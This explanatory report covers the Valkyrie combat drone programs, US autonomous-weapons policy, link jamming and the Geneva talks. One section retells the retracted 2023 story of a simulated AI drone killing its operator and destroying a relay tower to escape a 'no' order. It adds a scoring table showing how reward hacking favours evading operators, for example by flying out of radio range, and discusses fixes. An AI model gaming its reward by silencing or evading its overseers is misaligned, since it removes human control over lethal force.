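These tests are good evidence that the modular design works in the air, at least on the Vanguard. They show little about how well any of the programs would fight or how Prism makes decisions. The public accounts do not establish whether Northrop trained any part of Prism. Press coverage calls it AI, but that label can cover hand-written rules as well as neural networks. A partner's program could contain a learned agent even if Prism does not. The programs Northrop's partners have offered include "tactical combat algorithms", but in January Northrop was still negotiating with subcontractors for the Marine aircraft, so it is not clear what software the Valkyrie will carry.

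### The 2026 flight and the schedule

In April 2026, the Marines flew a rocket-launched Valkyrie in southern California with several F-35s and an F/A-18. Kratos announced the flight in August. According to its press release in Seapower Magazine, the drone demonstrated electronic warfare and a beyond-line-of-sight data link. Shadforth had mentioned an April flight at China Lake, a Navy test range, to test payloads and their integration. This was almost certainly the same flight, so the Marines support the basic account. But only Kratos claims that the drone met its electronic warfare objectives, and it did not describe those objectives or the radars involved.

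The data link matters because the radio signals that normally control drones travel in roughly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. For a station at ground level, the usual estimate of the maximum range in nautical miles is 1.23 times the square root of the drone's altitude in feet. That gives about 246 nautical miles at 40,000 feet, but only 39 at 1,000 feet. A Valkyrie flying low to avoid radar would soon lose contact with its base, so the operator would need a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal. Kratos did not identify the relay it used. An enemy can also jam a long-range link, and the release does not mention any attempt to jam this one.

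During the flight, a Marine operator took over control from Kratos's ground station, using a display made by Autonodyne, one of Northrop's Prism partners. The display followed a government standard for connecting autonomy software to other equipment. The Marines want one controller for all their drones so that troops can hand an aircraft from one operator to another, an officer said in Breaking Defense's *With unmanned systems in the forefront, Marine Corps evolves how it operates* (2026). The April flight was a useful step toward that. However, Kratos's announcement does not mention Prism, and there is no public report of Prism flying a Valkyrie.

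The version with wheels has fallen behind schedule. Kratos announced it in August 2024 and hoped to fly it "soon", then aimed for early 2026. In April, the Marines expected a first runway flight in mid- to late summer. After the crash on 4 August, Trevithick could not confirm whether this version had flown, though Kratos had finished some of the aircraft and was building others.

The dates given for the prototypes also differ. In January, the Marines hoped to receive the first one by the end of 2026, and Kratos later expected to complete it that summer. But Shadforth said the goal for "deliverable prototypes" was summer 2029. These would go to VMX-1, the Marine squadron that tests new aircraft under realistic conditions. The earlier dates probably refer to an aircraft without its full mission equipment. Colonel Richard Rusnok, who heads a branch of the Marines' aviation planning group, expected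 two or three years of development tests, followed by trials with VMX-1 in "about 2029" and then service with combat units. The initial 24 months of the Northrop contract end in early 2028, so the Marines will have to extend it or find another way to pay for the remaining work.

Some of that work is basic. In 2025, Colonel Derek Brannon, then director of the planning group, said the Marines still had much to learn about flying the drone beside an F-35 and "not hitting each other."

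### The German version

Airbus is developing another version, the U740 Valkyrie, for the German Air Force. Airbus (2025) announced the partnership with Kratos in July 2025 and later bought two aircraft, which it began fitting out at Manching, near Munich. It aims to have a combat-ready drone by 2029. Airbus (2026) described the project in March as an offer to the German Air Force, so the 2029 date is a company target and does not mean that Germany has ordered a fleet.

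The German version differs mainly in its mission system, MARS (Multiplatform Autonomous Reconfigurable and Secure). Airbus (2026) describes MARS as an onboard computing system built on open standards, which should make it easier for the drone to work with crewed aircraft such as the Eurofighter. MARS includes MindShare, "AI-supported" software that takes over the pilot's role, according to Aerospace Testing International. Airbus intends to spread MindShare across several crewed and uncrewed aircraft to coordinate them as a group. As with Prism, it is not publicly clear how much of the software is learned.

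Airbus's sales pitch relies heavily on sovereignty. The company promises European forces full control over the software, mission data and system hardware, so they could change how the drone behaves without asking an American supplier. That would be an advantage if American and European priorities diverged in a war. But Germany would still depend on Kratos for the airframe, and probably for spare parts.

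The U740 first flew in Europe on 29 September 2026, at an undisclosed site in the north of the continent, and Airbus announced the flight on 12 October. It took off by rocket, reached Mach 0.8 and adjusted its mission in flight, according to the company statement quoted by D'Urso. Airbus claimed the flight met all its objectives. In March, however, the company had spoken of a first flight with the European mission system, MARS, and in October it left flight tests of that system for later. The September flight therefore mainly tested an airframe that had been flying in the United States since 2019. It also showed that the August crash had not grounded every Valkyrie for long.

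In May, Airbus (2026) said that after the MARS tests it plans to run trials with military users, add an initial ability to attack ground targets, and fly the drone with the Eurofighter.

The three programs use similar airframes but get their autonomy software from different suppliers.

| Program | Software supplier | Is the software learned? | Has it flown on a Valkyrie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL tests, 2023 | AFRL's AACO team | yes, by reinforcement learning | yes, in July and August 2023 |
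| Marine Corps MUX TACAIR | Northrop Grumman (Prism), with room for other companies' programs | not publicly clear | no public report; tested on the Model 437 |
| German U740 | Airbus (MARS, including MindShare) | "AI-supported", but not publicly clear how | flight tests to follow the September 2026 flight |

This arrangement lets Kratos sell the same basic aircraft to customers who want different software, but each customer has to test its own combination of aircraft and software. AFRL's 2023 flights are not evidence that Prism or MARS is safe, and the hazard analysis by Bowers and Thomas covered the protections around AFRL's agent. The Marines and Airbus will have to check separately how their software hands over control, what limits it operates within, and what the drone does when it loses contact with its operator.

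## The dispute over autonomy in combat aircraft

The dispute over autonomy in combat aircraft is mostly about whether software may decide to use a weapon, since autopilots have flown aircraft for decades. Public debate often confuses this with the question of whether software may fly a combat aircraft. The agents that flew the Valkyrie in 2023 only controlled its flight. The drone was unarmed, and people could shut the software off.

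Flying and firing still affect each other. An agent that chooses where to fly also influences what the sensors see and which targets come within range. By the time a pilot receives a request to fire, software may have found the target, identified it and ranked it above others. Even if the pilot makes the final decision, they may depend on the software for nearly everything they know about the target.

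### What officials and critics want

In 2023, the two generals then leading the Air Force's drone wingman effort said that humans would still make the final decisions. Major General Scott Jobe, who set the requirements, had told reporters in late 2022 that he would not let a robot "go out and just start shooting at things," according to Lipton. He said that a person would always decide when and how a drone engaged an enemy, and that developers were building a firewall around some of the AI's functions. Jobe compared the drone to an extension of a fighter's weapons bay. Brigadier General Dale White, who ran the purchasing program, was also concerned that a pilot could die if a drone wingman behaved unexpectedly.

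Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2024 that not having AI in air combat was a security risk. Someone can agree with him and still want a human to approve every shot. Demarest reported that Colonel Hamilton, the Air Force's AI test chief, said on a webcast that autonomy had to "empower the decision-maker."

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for international limits on autonomous weapons, told Lipton that "outsourcing killing to machines" crosses a moral line. She objects to sensors, rather than people, determining who dies, so software that made fewer mistakes would not resolve her objection.

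*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the think tank CSIS, makes an economic and moral case for moving crews out of combat. It cites the loss of a US F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, after which 155 aircraft and hundreds of people helped rescue the two crew members. Bondar and Mande want humans to move first to remote-control stations and eventually "onto the loop", where they supervise the machines and can step in but no longer approve each action. They do not call for scrapping crewed fighters. But if drones did replace those fighters, no pilot would be nearby to approve a shot, and approval would have to travel over a longer and more vulnerable radio link.

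### What Pentagon policy requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may track them, rank them and time the shot.

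Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate", but it sets some specific requirements. The military must test the weapon against opponents who adapt to it. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and turn functions on and off. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

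The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The judgment could come earlier, when a commander decides to send a weapon into a particular area for a limited time. Jobe's promise was therefore stricter than the policy, and the Air Force could drop it without breaking the directive. When Lipton asked the Pentagon whether its drones might eventually carry out lethal strikes without human approval, a spokeswoman said the question was too hypothetical to answer.

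The directive requires extra review of autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, as the following invented examples show.

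| What the Valkyrie does | Probable treatment | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Flies unarmed under an AI agent's control | outside the directive | no |
| Attacks one jet that a pilot selected, choosing when to fire | semi-autonomous | no |
| Attacks a flight of four jets that a pilot selected, choosing the order | semi-autonomous | no |
| Finds and jams radars by itself | autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | probably not |
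| Shoots down missiles aimed at it, under supervision | defense of an uncrewed vehicle | no |
| Searches an area and fires at any enemy fighter it finds | autonomous | yes, before development and before use |

The four-jet example follows from the directive's definition of a "specific target group", which includes a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A pilot could make one decision and leave the drone to carry out four attacks. Selecting a general type, such as every fighter of a certain model, would not qualify. The jamming exemption may allow the Marines, who first wanted the Valkyrie for electronic warfare, to give it considerable freedom to jam without a senior review.

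Officials must also review an approved autonomous weapon again if the military changes its algorithms so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. This could slow the modular approach that Northrop and Airbus are pursuing, at least for software that selects targets.

The directive neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon, but sets out when a system needs extra scrutiny, according to Lawfare. Many people have misread it as a ban. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the department thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a secret stockpile of them. The 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through the process but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

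Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the rewritten directive for keeping ambiguous language on human judgment and for allowing the US to continue developing these weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The ambiguous language is useful because a ship's defenses may have seconds to stop a missile, while a planned strike on a building can wait for a person to decide. But it also makes the directive hard to enforce, because an official can call almost any level of human judgment "appropriate" if the directive sets no minimum.

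The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of military AI but also requires systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". An operational Valkyrie may therefore have to meet different rules from those issued in 2023.

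The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons were still in dispute in July, when Tan (2026) discussed the revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Bondar and Mande want the definitions to cover software that assigns targets to other machines. Suppose a program on a ground station chose targets for four Valkyries, and each drone attacked the target it was given. A reviewer who examined each drone separately might miss the software that chose the targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported committee approval of the rules in July, an early step toward a law.

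### When the radio link fails

Human sign-off depends on a working link between the person and the drone. Bondar and Mande call this link the "tether" and consider it the main weakness of today's uncrewed systems. An enemy can jam it, and terrain or the curve of the Earth can block it. The former official writing in *War on the Rocks* also argues that electronic warfare in Ukraine has shown why militaries need AI-enabled weapons.

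The risk of losing contact with the pilot is a strong argument for letting software fly the aircraft. Most small drones in Ukraine need a pilot's constant attention, and many crash or drift away when they lose contact. A Valkyrie that can navigate and return by itself avoids that problem even if it has no authority to fire.

The argument for letting a drone fire after it loses contact is weaker, because the drone has several options. It could hold fire and go home, attack only targets that a pilot had already selected, or choose new ones. Holding fire keeps the promise that a human will approve attacks, but it also lets an enemy stop the drone from firing by jamming its link, perhaps when the fighter behind it most needs its missiles. Attacking preselected targets is a compromise, similar to what pilots already accept when they launch a missile that homes in on its target without further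 help. However, the situation may change after the pilot's decision, and a jammed link would prevent the pilot from calling off the attack.

A loyal wingman has some protection from jamming because its controller can be close. Other things being equal, a signal from a fighter 10 miles away arrives 100 times as strong as one from a jammer 100 miles away. But a drone that flies far ahead to attack air defenses may be closer to the jammer than to the fighter, which gives the jammer the advantage. The Marines tested a long-range link in 2026, but with no reported jamming, the test does not show whether the link would work under attack.

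Critics can also cite jamming as a reason to keep a human in control. An enemy that can disrupt communications will probably also try to deceive the drone's sensors, and Lipton describes concerns about virtual camouflage that makes one object look like another. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Stratton and Kehrt that AI may do unintended and harmful things in conditions it was not trained for, and that testing it in every relevant environment is very difficult. If the drone chooses new targets after losing contact, nobody can correct its mistakes.

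The directive does not fully settle whether a drone may keep attacking after it loses contact. It counts jamming as a possible cause of failure and requires designers to minimize unintended attacks, but it specifies that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets." Senior officials could approve a drone that keeps attacking if they were satisfied with its limits and testing.

Bondar and Mande also warn that Russia is moving ahead, but their evidence is uneven. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They do not show that removing human approval has made Russia's drones more effective, though Russia may well be learning quickly from the war.

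### When there is too little time

Bondar and Mande also argue that people will not be able to keep up with the amount of data and the pace of decisions in future combat. How much this matters for a Valkyrie depends on the range. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 490 knots, about the Valkyrie's top speed at high altitude, close at 16 nautical miles per minute. If they start 40 miles apart, they meet in almost two and a half minutes, and a pilot who takes five seconds to approve a shot lets them close only 1.4 miles. If they start one mile apart, they meet in under four seconds, before the pilot has answered.

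Human approval is therefore more practical for the long-range fights that AFRL wanted its agents to learn than for dogfights. It becomes harder when one pilot controls several drones. In AFRL's 2025 test, each fighter pilot controlled two Valkyries. If a pilot controlled four and each drone sent two requests at once, eight five-second decisions would take 40 seconds, and the two sides would get 11 miles closer in that time. The pilot would also be flying a fighter and watching for threats.

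The pilot could save time by approving a whole group of targets, as the directive allows, or by accepting the software's recommendations with little checking. In either case, a person would still approve the attacks but would exercise less judgment over each one. If the Air Force wants approval to involve real judgment, it has to limit how many requests one pilot receives and show that pilots can reject bad ones. It has not published results on either point from the Valkyrie tests.

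Speed is a stronger reason for autonomy in defense, because a drone may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The directive already exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed aircraft against such objects.

### The story of the drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, two months before AFRL's agents first flew the Valkyrie, Hamilton told a conference in London about a supposed simulation in which an AI drone turned on its operator. The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final yes or no. It earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

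After the story spread widely, Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* (2023). "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force had run, but found no evidence for the original account (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

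To illustrate the reward logic, suppose an agent earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. There are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three. The agent may attack unless it receives an order not to. The table shows the agent's total score under three scoring rules, with a penalty of 50 points for each act the trainers have thought to punish.

| Agent's behavior | No penalties | Penalty for killing the operator | Penalties for killing the operator and destroying the tower |
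|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys and destroys seven sites | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then all ten | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Flies out of radio range, then destroys all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each penalty discourages the act it applies to. But the agent still loses 30 points by obeying, so any way of avoiding the operator's orders will earn it a higher score if the penalty is below 30. The trainers would have to anticipate every such method.

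They could instead give points only for sites the operator had approved. The agent would still earn 70 points by obeying, but none if it silenced the operator at the start. This removes the reason to attack the operator or the tower. But if the agent influenced what the operator saw, it might earn more by making the three forbidden sites look like legitimate targets.

Trainers can also block an action, and The War Zone asked why the supposed simulation relied on point deductions when a geofence could have prevented attacks on friendly forces. Separate software could block a weapon's release without a valid approval, whatever score the agent expected. Jobe's firewall sounds like this kind of protection. It would have to work independently of the learned agent, and engineers would need to check it for gaps like those Bowers and Thomas found in the Valkyrie's flight limits.

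Hamilton's story also depends on what the drone does when it receives no instructions. If it needs approval before firing, killing the operator would not help it fire, because no approval would come. The attack would help only if the drone were allowed to fire when it received no reply. Designers face the same choice when they decide what a drone should do after an enemy jams its link.

The story is not evidence that a Valkyrie ever attacked or tried to attack anyone, even in simulation. People connected it with the drone partly because Hamilton oversaw flight-test crews at Eglin, where AFRL flew its agents that summer. As far as is known, those agents had no command to fire. An agent can learn to attack its operator only if the simulator makes the operator a possible target and the agent can gain reward by attacking. The story is a reasonable warning about badly designed rewards, but it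 does not show how likely AFRL was to make that mistake.

### The UN talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing possible international rules on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they would "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules.

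About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The convention decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down."

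Governments have not yet agreed on whether the rules will be binding or how much human control they will require. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets could still allow a pilot to assign a Valkyrie a group of four jets as targets. A rule requiring a human to approve each shot would prohibit this and would be stricter than current US policy. The Marines expect to begin operational trials of their Valkyries in about 2029, a year after the new deadline.
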